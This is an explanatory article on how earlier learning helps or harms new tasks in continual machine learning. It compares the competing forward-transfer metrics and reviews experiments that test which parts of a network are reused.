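# How earlier learning helps or harms new tasks in lifelong machine learning

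## What does it mean for earlier learning to help or harm a new task?

Lifelong learning, or continual learning, is the branch of machine learning that studies systems which learn tasks one after another, without retraining on everything each time. For example, engineers might train an image classifier on photographs of birds in January and want it to learn insects in March without going back through the bird photographs. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi describe continual learning as learning incrementally from a stream of data whose make-up changes over time. People learn this way all their lives, but neural networks do it badly enough that companies tend to periodically discard the trained network and train a new one on all the data, old and new, at considerable cost.

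Much of the trouble in lifelong learning is forgetting. For example, a classifier trained on birds and then on insects can lose its ability to recognise birds. Learning birds first can also affect how easily the classifier learns insects. It might help, since both groups have wings, legs and mottled brown colouring, but it can also make no difference or make insects harder to learn. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) treats forgetting and harm to later tasks as separate problems of lifelong learning, and notes that researchers have mostly worked on forgetting.

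### One network, two tasks

As a toy problem, researchers often split MNIST, a large collection of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. Suppose a small network starts learning these tasks in order.

A picture enters the network as a grid of brightness values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights (adjustable numbers, random at the start), adds up the results, puts them through a simple non-linear step and passes them on. The numbers produced near the end are the network's features, a sort of internal description of the picture. The last step, the readout, combines the features into a score for "0" and a score for "1", and the digit with the higher score is the answer.

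During training, the computer shows the network a 0, compares the scores with the right answer, works out which direction of change in each weight would shrink the error, and moves each weight slightly that way. It then does the same with the next picture, many thousands of times. The changes run through all the layers, so features and readout develop together, and nobody specifies what the features should be. Several features could distinguish a 0 from a 1. A 0 usually takes more ink, has a hole in the middle, and curves where a 1 is straight. Using any of these differences reduces the error, and a network may end up using some blend of them.

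The 2s and 3s then replace the 0s and 1s. Unless someone kept a few of the old pictures, only the weights remain from the first task. The readout has scores only for 0 and 1, so the researcher adds two new outputs with random weights. Until these have had some training, their answers are guesses, however good the underlying features are. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by testing the features separately with a probe, a small classifier trained on frozen features to see what can be learned easily from them.

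When a network that can tell 0 from 1 learns to tell 2 from 3, how much its old features help depends on which ones it learned. A detector for curved strokes is useful right away, because the bottom of a 3 is curved and the bottom of a 2 is flat. A detector for holes doesn't help, because neither digit normally has one, and measuring the amount of ink helps little, because both digits use about the same amount. So two networks could both classify 0 and 1 perfectly and still differ in how useful their features are for telling 2 from 3.

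Earlier learning can do outright harm if the set-up is changed so that both tasks share the same two outputs, "even" and "odd". A network trained only on 0s and 1s can succeed by learning that round digits are even and straight ones are odd. When the new task introduces 3s, which are odd but rounder than 2s, this rule consistently labels them wrongly. A network with random weights would do better at first, because its guesses would be right about half the time.

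Telling 0 from 1 is the source task, where the knowledge comes from, and telling 2 from 3 is the target task. Forward transfer is the effect of the earlier learning on learning the new task. The curve detector gives positive forward transfer, while the round-means-even rule gives negative forward transfer, or just negative transfer. Negative transfer means that the learner does worse on the new task than it would have without the earlier knowledge. A poor score on 2s and 3s is not enough to show this, because 2s and 3s might be hard to tell apart. Researchers therefore need a scratch baseline, which is the same network trained on the new task alone with the same data and compute. Even with a baseline, "worse" can be ambiguous, because a network can start behind its baseline and finish ahead of it. This is one reason the formal measures of transfer disagree.

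Backward transfer is the effect of learning a new task on the old ones. It can be positive, as when a pianist takes up the violin, has to find every note by ear, and may return to the piano hearing better. Negative backward transfer is called forgetting. Its cause is easiest to see in fine-tuning, the simplest way to learn a second task, where training continues from the old weights on the new data. *Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for adjusting all of a network's parameters without freezing or constraining any of them. When a network that has learned 0s and 1s is fine-tuned on 2s and 3s, the error is calculated only from the new digits. It doesn't measure how well the network still handles the old ones, so the weights drift away from the values that worked for them. The network has enough capacity for both tasks. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, it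 can learn both if the examples are mixed together.

### Where the old knowledge sits

A learner can reuse only what it has kept. Consolidation means storing what was learned from a task in a form that survives later learning. The learner can store it in three places: the network's weights, a collection of examples, and a written memory.

A model can use knowledge stored in its weights without looking anything up. But according to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), changing the weights takes a lot of computation and can overwrite or distort what they held before. One remedy is to make the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks harder to change. Another is to keep all the old weights fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A firm could train one adapter for contracts and another for medical records,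 then use whichever the job needs with the same language model. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists the advantage that engineers can add, remove or replace such modules without disturbing the underlying model. How well an adapter works still depends on how it fits with what the large model already computes.

In replay, the most literal kind of memory, the researcher keeps a few hundred of the 0s and 1s and mixes them into the training on 2s and 3s. The training error then includes the old digits, so it rises if the weights change in ways that make the network worse at them. Keeping every example would deal with forgetting, but storage and training time would grow with every task. The effect of replay on the new task is less obvious, because the stored 0s and 1s preserve the curve detector but also some support for the rule that round means even.

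Written memory is used mostly by agents, programs in which a language model works through a job over many steps, running code or searching files as it goes. After a job, the agent writes down what it learned as notes or scripts. Before the next job, the relevant parts are added to the model's prompt, and its weights stay unchanged. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) favours this method for learning from experience, arguing that updating weights often enough would be impractically slow and expensive. *Learning to Remember* (2026) notes that people can also read and correct text. However, a summary may omit the evidence needed to check it later.

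Much the same knowledge can be stored in more than one of these places. *Route to Remember* (2026) moves a user's facts out of text and into weights, and proposes using weights for information that recurs or that many users share, and text for recent information.

### The driver who reaches for the clutch

The term "negative transfer" comes from psychology, and a common example is a driver who switches from a manual car to an automatic. While learning to drive the manual, she tells herself each step: press the clutch with the left foot, lift the right foot off the gas, move a hand to the stick. As the National Academies' *Transfer* explains, practice turns these verbal rules into an automatic routine, and she may no longer be fully aware of what her feet are doing. When she later drives an automatic, she reaches for the missing clutch with her left foot as the car speeds up, and sometimes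 presses the brake instead.

Her left-foot habit is right for a manual car, and the better she learned it, the more readily it is triggered. Most of what she knows about driving, such as steering, using the mirrors and judging gaps, carries over to the automatic, and she is surely safer in it than someone who has never driven. She therefore shows negative transfer in what her left foot does and strong positive transfer in driving as a whole. Similarly, Perkins and Salomon (1992) observe in *Transfer of Learning* that people find a related language easier to learn than an unrelated one, but carry over word order and pronunciation that don't belong in it. A sailor who moves to a ship with new equipment may also react to an alarm faster than a novice would, but hit the wrong switch because it sits where the right one used to be.

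Perkins and Salomon thought that negative transfer mostly causes trouble early on, and that learners correct for it with experience. That may well be true of people, but for a network it is an open question each time whether more training on the new task will undo the damage.

Machine learning borrowed the term "transfer" and its meaning from psychology. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) makes this link explicit. It also notes that learning to ride a bicycle does not help anyone learn the piano faster, an example of no transfer. Bozinovski (2020) reviews neural network research from 1976 to 1981, including an application to images of letters, that already distinguished positive transfer, negative transfer and no transfer.

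### Three failures that look alike

A network that does badly after a long series of tasks may have forgotten an earlier one. For example, it could once tell 0 from 1, and now it can't. Similarly, a driver might stall her old manual car after ten years of driving automatics.

A model may also suffer from negative transfer, where what it learned from old tasks makes it do worse on a new one, even if it still does well on the old ones. Similarly, a driver used to a manual car may reach for the clutch in an automatic.

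The network may also have lost its plasticity, the ability to adapt its weights to new data. It then learns any new task badly, whatever the earlier tasks were about. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), the network may fail to reduce its error even on the examples it trains on, or it may reduce that error but still do badly on examples it has not seen. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) studies loss of plasticity over thousands of image tasks.

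The literature does not always distinguish between these. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) points out that in continual learning "negative transfer" can mean either old knowledge interfering with new tasks or new learning erasing old knowledge. Researchers who train one network on several tasks at the same time also use the term for interference between those tasks. The psychologists' narrower sense, in which the harm always falls on the later task, avoids much of this confusion.

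Forgetting is easy to spot because it shows up on old tasks. Negative transfer and loss of plasticity both lower the score on the new task, so telling them apart requires asking whether the content of the earlier tasks matters. If the network would have learned its 2s and 3s well after some other source task of the same length, the 0s and 1s caused the problem. If it would have struggled after any earlier task, the long training itself is the more likely cause. Ahn and colleagues, who work with simulated robots that learn by trial and error, use this kind of dependence on content to argue that negative transfer should be treated as a separate problem. Actual tests are more involved but follow the same logic.

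It matters in practice whether a network is forgetting old tasks or whether its earlier learning is interfering with a new one, because the remedies conflict. Holding old weights in place protects against forgetting, but may also preserve the learned behavior that interferes with the new task. Resetting the network to random weights removes that behavior, but also erases everything else the network learned.

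Agents with written memory show negative transfer almost in isolation. If the model's weights never change, training cannot erase an old skill or reduce the capacity to learn, but the agent can still go wrong by relying on its own notes. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that remembered a routine for writing files in R and applied it to C++, where it does not fit. Wu, Passenger and Song (2026), in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, followed an agent through games that come without instructions and in which each new level is in effect a new task. In one game the horizontal controls flip between levels. The agent recorded the direction that worked on level 4, used it on level 5 and went the wrong way. Checking the record of level 4 would not have helped, because the belief was true on that level. It helped to stop storing the direction as a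 fact, and in two of the runs the agent rewrote its script so that it would not run without a fresh value for the direction.

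## How is transfer measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Researchers can compare an experienced learner with one that starts from scratch before, during, or after training on the new task. The results can differ, and sometimes one comparison shows that earlier learning helped while another shows that it hurt.

Suppose that two networks of the same design learn to sort pictures into ten kinds. One has learned another task before, and the other starts from random weights. A researcher tests both before training and at three equally spaced checks during it, and gets these (invented) accuracies:

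| | Before training | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced network | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Scratch network | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The experienced network learns faster, but the scratch network ends up slightly better. Did the earlier task help?

### Accuracy before training

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed a definition of forward transfer that papers still cite. After each task, they test the network on every task in the sequence, including those it has not reached yet. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $i$, and let $b_j$ be the accuracy on task $j$ of a network with random weights. For a sequence of $T$ tasks, forward transfer is

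$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i-1,i} - b_i\right)$$

So they take the score on each task just before training on it, subtract what an untrained network would score, and average the differences. The sum starts at the second task because nothing comes before the first. The example has only one new task, so the result is 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02, or slight harm.

That −0.02 means very little. Guessing among ten kinds gives an accuracy of 0.10, and both networks score close to that. On a test of a thousand pictures, either score could easily be off by 0.01 through luck.

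The readout also causes a deeper problem. In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato split CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, into twenty tasks of five kinds each. The network had a separate readout for each task, so its score before training on a task came from a readout that could only guess. The network was given only a number to identify each task, and they note that one should not expect much positive forward transfer in that case.

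The measure makes more sense when tasks share their outputs. In another of their experiments, every task contained the same ten handwritten digits, rotated by a different angle for each task. A network that can read digits at one angle may well read some of them at the next without further training. Shared outputs also make real harm measurable. The formula would give a clearly negative number on 2s and 3s for a network that follows the rule "round means even".

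### The area between the learning curves

Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, compare the whole course of training. They average the learner's success rate over the time it spends training on a task. This average is the area under the learning curve, or AUC. They calculate the same area for a learner that trains on that task alone, and define forward transfer as

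$$\text{FT} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{scratch}}}{1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{scratch}}}$$

In the example, the experienced network averages 0.667 over the three checks and the scratch network averages 0.55. The difference, 0.117, divided by 0.45 (the gap between the scratch network's average and a perfect 1.0) is about +0.26. By this measure, the earlier task helped a good deal.

The division roughly adjusts for how much room a task leaves for improvement, since a learner can't gain much on a task that is already easy from scratch. The score can't exceed +1, but it has no fixed lower limit. The same loss in average success rate therefore counts for more on an easy task: a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 gives −1, while a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 gives about −0.13. As a result, a few easy tasks can dominate an average over many. If the scratch learner succeeds every time from the start, the formula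 divides by zero. Wołczyk and colleagues avoided such cases by choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard to learn in a million training steps.

Measured transfer also depends on how long training lasts. If the researcher in the example had stopped at the second check, the result would have been +0.33 instead of +0.26. If she had continued, with the scratch network staying at 0.85 and the other at 0.80, the gap between their averages would have shrunk at every check. Measured transfer would have reached zero after seven more checks and been negative after that. Counting the score before training as a fourth check would also change the original result, from +0.26 to +0.15.

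The measure is still useful. For a robot whose parts wear out as it practises, learning faster is often the main goal. But the result depends on the training budget as well as the learner, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

### Accuracy of a probe

Both measures so far test features and readout together. A probe tests the features alone. The researcher trains the probe, $g_k$, on the frozen features $f(x)$ of $k$ labelled examples of each class in the new task. She then tests it on $n$ other examples, with right answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$:

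$$A_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[g_k(f(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

The bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so $A_k$ is the probe's accuracy. Measuring transfer requires subtracting the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the features of a comparison network, such as an untrained one. With a small $k$, such as five, the probe does well only if the features already separate the classes neatly, but with thousands of examples it can compensate for features that don't.

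We can't determine from the table of accuracies what a probe would have found. The experienced network's quick start suggests its features were useful, but training may have changed those features a great deal by the first accuracy check.

A probe's result also depends on where in the network the researcher takes the features. Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026), in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, trained simple classifiers to recognise Alzheimer's disease from the features of a model of brain scans, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers using features from the middle of the model scored 0.528 with no labelled examples and 0.825 with five per class. Classifiers using the model's complete representation stayed close to 0.5 with up to three examples per class. A researcher who had tried only the complete representation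 might have concluded that the model contained no useful information about the disease.

### Error with and without the source

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, compare the errors that remain after training. Let $A(S,T)$ be the model that an algorithm $A$ produces from source data $S$ and target data $T$, and let $A(\emptyset,T)$ be the model that the same algorithm produces from the target data alone. If $R$ is the expected error on the target task, the negative transfer gap is

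$$\text{NTG} = R(A(S,T)) - R(A(\emptyset,T))$$

A positive gap means harm, the opposite of the sign convention in the other formulas. In the example, the final errors are 0.20 and 0.15, so the gap is +0.05. By this measure the earlier task did harm, even though it seemed to help considerably when measured by the area between the curves.

Wang and colleagues had in mind algorithms that have access to source and target data at the same time. A lifelong learner usually has only the weights it learned on the source task, so in that case "with the source" means starting from those weights. For an agent with written memory, it means giving the agent access to its notes.

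Other researchers call nearly the same comparison forward transfer. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) takes the accuracy on each new task right after training on it and subtracts the accuracy of an independent model trained only on that task. On a sequence of tasks made from CIFAR photographs, the paper's own method gained 6.1 percentage points, against 0.17 for elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The paper takes its formula for backward transfer from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, but not its formula for forward transfer. An "FWT" reported for the same network can therefore be based on its score before training on a task in one paper and after training in another, even though the notation is similar.

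### Why the algorithm must stay the same

The negative transfer gap compares an algorithm with itself. Wang and colleagues arrived at this definition by ruling out two alternatives.

One way to measure transfer is to compare the best possible algorithm that has the source data with the best possible algorithm that doesn't. Negative transfer is impossible by this measure. An algorithm that has the source data can ignore it, so the best one with the data is always at least as good as the best one without it.

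The other approach is to compare one particular transfer algorithm with the best possible algorithm trained on the target alone. Nobody can measure this, because nobody knows what the best possible algorithm would achieve. It would also give absurd results, since a mediocre algorithm that never uses the source data would count as negative transfer merely because better algorithms exist.

Suppose a team fine-tunes an old network and reaches 80% accuracy, while another group has published 85% for a larger network trained from scratch. The five-point gap could come from the old task or from the difference in network size. To isolate the effect of the old task, the team also has to train the same network from scratch.

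Researchers also face an awkward choice of step size when they compare a trained network with one that starts from random weights. A step size that suits random weights may be too large for a trained network and damage its features in the first few minutes. If both networks use the same step size, they differ only in their starting weights, but the comparison may underrate the earlier learning. Tuning each network separately shows the best each can do, but then they differ in step size as well. Either choice seems defensible, as long as the researchers explain which one they made. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on settings like these.

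A baseline may also have been trained on other data beforehand. In most of their experiments, Wang and colleagues started both versions of the algorithm from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The gap between the two versions therefore measures what the source data adds beyond ImageNet training, and a network with random weights might have gained much more from the source data. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato included "independent" networks, one per task, among the methods they compared. Each had only a twentieth as many hidden units as the main network and could start as a copy of the previous task's network. They did not calculate forward transfer from these networks, which would have made a poor scratch baseline because they were too small and might already have been trained on earlier tasks.

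### Why the amount of target data matters

Wang and colleagues also showed that the same source can count as helpful or harmful depending on how much the learner can learn from the target task itself. In one experiment, the target task was to recognise 31 kinds of object in photographs from an SLR camera, and the source was Amazon product pictures of the same kinds of object. The algorithm, DANN, learns features from which a second network can't identify the collection a picture belongs to. They used half of the camera photographs for training and half for testing, and varied how many of the training photographs had labels.

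| Training photographs with labels | Accuracy with Amazon pictures | Accuracy without them | Negative transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 2.5% | −73.7 |
| 10% | 78.6% | 50.2% | −28.4 |
| 30% | 80.2% | 78.7% | −1.5 |
| 50% | 84.5% | 89.1% | +4.6 |

(The third column follows from the other two by subtraction.)

The Amazon pictures raise accuracy by 74 percentage points when none of the photographs are labelled, but lower it when half are. Accuracy with the Amazon pictures rises at every step as labels are added, but accuracy without them rises faster. Without the pictures or any labels, the algorithm can only guess, and almost any related source would improve on that. Once it has enough labelled photographs of the right kind, the product pictures mostly interfere with learning.

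The turning point depends on the source and on the algorithm. When the source was webcam photographs, which look more like the SLR photographs, it still helped by 11.7 points with half of the labels available. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of DANN that gives less weight to source pictures that look unlike the target. With the Amazon pictures and half of the labels, this version had a gap of −4.1, compared with +4.6 for the original. They point out that labelled target data strengthens the baseline, which makes harm more likely, but also lets a good algorithm identify which parts of the source are useful.

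So the claim that Amazon pictures harm the recognition of camera photographs holds for a particular algorithm and number of labels, not for the two collections of pictures in general. I expect the same is true of most claims that one task harms another.

Wang and colleagues could fill in the first row of the table because they had labels for the test photographs, even though the algorithm had none to learn from. Someone with no labelled target data can't calculate the gap, as *A Survey on Negative Transfer* points out. This is also when people most need a source.

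### What papers from 2026 call forward transfer

Ullah, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation*, trained a network to outline parts of the heart in ultrasound images. It learned from three collections of images in turn. They cite Lopez-Paz and Ranzato for their measures, but their forward transfer leaves out the untrained network. It is the average score on collections that the network has not trained on yet:

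$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{(i,j)\in U} A_{i,j}, \qquad U = \{(i,j): i<j\}$$

Here $A_{i,j}$ is the Dice score on collection $j$ after training on collection $i$. Dice measures how well the network's outline overlaps with an expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The nine methods compared scored between 0.35 and 0.44.

These numbers can't be negative, so they can't show harm. They also don't show how much the earlier training helped, because zero is not the natural baseline for a Dice score. For example, if the heart covers a tenth of an image, a program that marks the entire image as heart would score 0.18. Ullah and colleagues explain that their figure is an absolute score, not an improvement over an untrained network, and they treat it as a sign of how well the network generalises to new collections. That is reasonable to measure, but a reader who sees "FWT 0.44"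 in a table could easily mistake it for a large gain. Their own method's lead over the next best, 0.4366 against 0.4334, is also much smaller than the variation of 0.02 to 0.04 between repeated runs.

*ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains robots on a series of assembly tasks, such as inserting pegs and threading nuts. Its method carries two small networks from task to task. The actor adjusts the robot's movements, and the critic estimates how well they will turn out. The paper measures forward transfer as the average success rate during training on each task, which is the AUC from *Continual World* without the subtraction or the division. It reports the scratch baseline, which trains a new actor and critic for every task, in a separate row of the results.

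On a simulated sequence of three tasks, their method averaged 0.823 and the baseline, which starts afresh, averaged 0.741, so the benefit of the earlier tasks is about 0.08. EWC averaged 0.593, about 0.15 worse than starting afresh. Putting these averages into the *Continual World* formula gives roughly +0.32 for their method and −0.57 for EWC, although that benchmark does the division separately for each task.

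The average also includes the first task of each sequence, which has no earlier task to learn from. If both learners do equally well on it, the average gain on the other two tasks is about 0.12. Averages in *Continual World* include the first task too, but the effect is small because there are twenty tasks. The baseline in the robot study also builds on a large pretrained robot model, so the comparison measures the benefit of keeping the actor and critic, not what the pretrained model contributes.

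With real robots, Kim and colleagues instead measured the time until the robot succeeded in 19 out of 20 attempts. Keeping the actor and critic reduced this time by between 31.0% and 68.5%. People who run robots will probably find this the most useful measure, but it depends on the chosen target. In the invented example, the experienced network reaches an accuracy of 0.70 sooner than the scratch network, but only the scratch network reaches 0.85 by the end of training.

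In the brain-imaging study by Mamalakis and colleagues, measured forward transfer depends heavily on the choice of reference. They trained a model to reproduce brain scans, first from mostly healthy people and then from four further groups of patients and volunteers. A figure describes forward transfer as relative to an "independent reference", which seems to mean a model trained on each group alone, but the formula in the supplement subtracts the score of a network with random weights. This is a much lower baseline, since such a network can hardly reproduce a brain scan, and training on almost any other scans would improve on it.

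A badly trained scratch model makes transfer look good in the same way. If nobody had tuned the scratch network in the example and it had ended at 0.75, the negative transfer gap would have been −0.05 instead of +0.05. Transfer would have appeared helpful instead of harmful, even though the experienced network had not changed.

Mamalakis and colleagues also found that their forward-transfer scores rose when they counted the empty background around the brain as part of the image. The background is easy to reproduce, and including it raised one of their quality scores above 0.997 on two of the groups for all three methods they compared, so the score could hardly distinguish good methods from bad ones. Some of their other scores measure error, where lower is better, so a negative forward transfer on those scores indicates improvement.

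### What a transfer figure needs beside it

Since "forward transfer" has no single meaning, a paper that reports it should give the formula and state whether a positive or negative value means that earlier learning helped. It should describe the baseline's size, starting weights and any pretraining, and say whether the researchers tuned it as carefully as the experienced learner, so that readers can judge whether the comparison was fair. It should also give the amount of target data, the length of training and when transfer was measured, because any of these can reverse the result. If the paper uses a probe, it should report the number of examples per class and the layer that the features came from. If it reports an average, it should list the tasks included and show how much the results varied between runs.

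The experienced learner has had more total training than the baseline trained from scratch. Ignoring this difference is fair if the old network already exists and the only question is whether to reuse it. If someone is deciding whether to train on a source task in the first place, the comparison should include that training.

The simplest remedy is to publish both learning curves, including the scores before training. Readers can then calculate the starting difference, the area and the final gap, and decide whether they care more about a quick start or a good finish. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggested testing the network more often during training for much the same reason, to produce a learning curve for every task.

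## What exactly does a network reuse?

A transfer score can show that earlier learning helped without showing which part of the old network was responsible. A network that has learned to recognize the digits 0 and 1 starts learning 2 and 3 with all its existing weights. Any benefit could come from a curve detector, from the readout, or from weights whose size happens to make training easier. An engineer deciding which parts to keep and which to reset needs to know the source of the benefit.

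### What could carry over

The usual answer is that a network reuses general features. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) point out in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that networks trained on natural photographs tend to develop the same kind of first layer, which detects edges and patches of colour, whatever they are learning to recognise. A network that already has these detectors doesn't need to learn them again for a new task. Later layers are more specific to the original task.

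The readout can also be reused, but only if its old outputs are still meaningful in the new task. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) reports that engineers usually discard the old readout and keep the rest of the network.

A network might also reuse a sub-computation, which is a procedure that several of its parts carry out together. Researchers call these parts a circuit. For example, a language model that can add might reuse its addition circuit for one step of a longer calculation.

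A less obvious candidate is the low-level statistics of the weights. If weights are too large, signals grow from layer to layer until training becomes unstable, and if they are too small, the signals fade. Earlier training may have left the weights at a workable scale and improved their conditioning, meaning how evenly the error responds to changes in different weights. With poor conditioning, a step that suits some weights is far too large for others. A network with well-scaled, well-conditioned weights could learn a new task quickly even if none of its old detectors were relevant.

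Robots that learn by trial and error can carry over both the policy, also called the actor, and the critic that rates its movements to a new task. They could also use the old policy only to explore the new task, or keep the stored data from the old task.

### What each test can prove

| Test | What the researcher does | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a small classifier on frozen features | The information is present and easy to read |
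| Ablation | Switches off an old part after the network has learned the new task | The finished network relies on that part |
| Freezing | Keeps an old part fixed while the rest learns the new task | The part is good enough as it stands |
| Transplanting or resetting | Starts the new task with and without the old part | The part changes how well the network learns |

Probes give the weakest evidence of what a network reuses. A probe can do well on some easy benchmarks with untrained features, and even a convincing result doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. For example, a probe might recover the amount of ink in a digit from the features of a network that classifies digits only by their holes.

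Ablation shows that a network uses an old part if switching that part off does more damage than switching off others of the same size. It doesn't show that the old part helped the network learn, because the network might have built an equally good one from scratch. Only transplanting or resetting the part measures transfer directly, by comparing learning with and without it. But Yosinski and colleagues found that cutting a network in the middle separates layers that had adapted to each other, so a transplanted part can do badly even if it contains useful features.

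A poor probe result is also hard to interpret. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), Meng, Austin and Achim set out two conditions for a new readout to work. Let $U(x)$ be the features of a picture $x$, and $h(x)$ the right answer on the new task. A perfect readout requires that, for any two pictures,

$$U(x_a) = U(x_b) \;\Rightarrow\; h(x_a) = h(x_b)$$

Pictures that need different answers must have different features. If a network's only feature is whether a digit has a hole, 2s and 3s give the readout the same input, so training the readout cannot separate them.

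The features must also have a consistent format for a single readout to use them. Meng and colleagues scrambled a network's features in exactly reversible ways, then trained a readout on them. Using the same scramble for every picture barely changed the score (0.4099, compared with 0.4096 before), because the readout could learn to allow for it. The score fell to 0.345 with two different scrambles, 0.184 with eight, and 0.015 with a separate scramble for every picture. Undoing the scrambles restored it to 0.4096, which shows that the features had kept the information even when the readout couldn't use it. The scrambling was artificial, and ordinary networks may seldom have the problem so severely.

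Measuring success on the first task cannot replace any of these tests. Meng and colleagues compared nine pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-100 whose first-task scores differed by only 0.0036 on average. One network in each pair had extra training to preserve distinctions that later tasks would need. With few labelled examples of the new tasks, these networks scored 0.17 higher on average than their partners. But which features are worth keeping depends on the later tasks. In an experiment with pictures of simple 3D shapes, where every network was perfect on the first task, the same kind of extra training lowered the average score on new tasks from 0.641 to 0.604.

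### What survives when the pictures are shuffled

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang tried to separate the effect of reusing features from that of low-level statistics. They cut the new task's pictures into blocks and shuffled the blocks. This breaks up the shapes that a detector for eyes or wheels responds to, but leaves each picture's overall colours and brightness unchanged. If a pretrained network still has an advantage on the shuffled pictures, at least some of it must come from something more basic than recognising shapes.

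Some of the advantage remained, so feature reuse could not be the whole explanation. Neyshabur and colleagues also found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights ended up with similar weights and features, and stayed in the same region of low error. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly adjusts an existing solution.

A small adjustment to the weights can still produce new features. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) compares what individual detectors in an ImageNet-trained network responded to before and after further training on photographs of celebrities' faces. Some of the face detectors developed directly from old detectors, even in the middle layers. Others, especially in the higher layers, rarely resembled an earlier detector, but appeared surprisingly early in the new training. These visualizations show what a detector responds to but, like probes, not how much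 the network relies on that detector.

Yosinski and colleagues found stronger evidence that old layers help. They copied layers from one image network into another, then fine-tuned the whole network on its new data. Copying almost any number of layers could improve accuracy on new pictures, and the improvement lasted even after fine-tuning. But copying layers transfers the scale of the old weights along with their features, so this experiment alone can't separate the effects of the two.

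### A robot's parts, one at a time

*Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2022) reports the most thorough transplant experiment. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm on all 100 ordered pairs of ten tasks from their earlier *Continual World* benchmark, including each task followed by itself. The robot learned the first task, then started the second with some parts of its network carried over and the rest new. They measured forward transfer by the area between the learning curves, as in the benchmark, and repeated each experiment with ten random starts.

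The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains the actor and critic as separate networks with four hidden layers each. It normally makes the first 10,000 of a task's million moves at random. To carry over exploration, Wołczyk and colleagues let the old policy make these first moves instead.

| What the second task starts with | Average forward transfer | Pairs helped | Pairs harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
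| Critic | +0.20 | 54 | 5 |
| Exploration by the old policy | +0.09 | 28 | 9 |
| Actor | +0.06 | 30 | 5 |
| Critic, exploration and actor | +0.35 | 70 | 1 |
| Optimizer's running statistics | +0.02 | 19 | 5 |
| Stored data from the first task | −0.82 | 4 | 88 |
| Critic, frozen except for its readout | −1.29 | 0 | 100 |

(The remaining pairs showed no clear effect. The actor and critic had new readouts for the second task.)

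The critic matters most, even though the robot needs only the actor after training. The actor learns by adjusting its movements to raise the critic's estimates, so a critic that starts with useful knowledge probably guides it better from the beginning. The separate benefits of the three parts, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.06, add up to 0.35, the same as the robot's gain from all three together. Wołczyk and colleagues found this surprising because the parts depend on each other during training.

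Carrying over the old readouts as well doubled the actor network's forward transfer, from 0.06 to 0.12, but reduced the critic's from 0.20 to 0.15 and raised the number of harmed pairs from 5 to 19. A likely reason is that a command such as "move the gripper left" means the same thing in every task, while the value of that movement depends on the task's reward.

The last row of the table shows that the same critic weights that helped most as a starting point did enormous harm when frozen. For scale, a robot that never succeeds would score −1.29 on a task where a learner trained from scratch averages a success rate of 0.56. The critic's old features therefore needed further training to work on the new task.

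The effect also depended on which layers were frozen. Freezing the critic's first two layers gave −0.36, while freezing its last two gave +0.07. An image network would probably show the reverse, because its early layers are the more general ones. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the critic learns more abstract skills that require changes to its early layers. It may also matter that the robot's input is just twelve numbers describing the positions of its gripper and nearby objects, so nothing like an edge detector is needed. Wołczyk and colleagues also warn that freezing can disrupt this algorithm in other ways, since errors in the critic also affect the actor's training, so the result doesn't prove that the old features were useless.

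The stored data may have done so much harm partly because it ties the critic to the old task. When the robot learned the second task while also imitating its old actor's outputs on stored data, transfer was close to zero (+0.01). When it had to imitate the old critic's outputs too, transfer fell to −0.56. Like the result with the frozen critic, this suggests that old value estimates help only if the robot can revise them.

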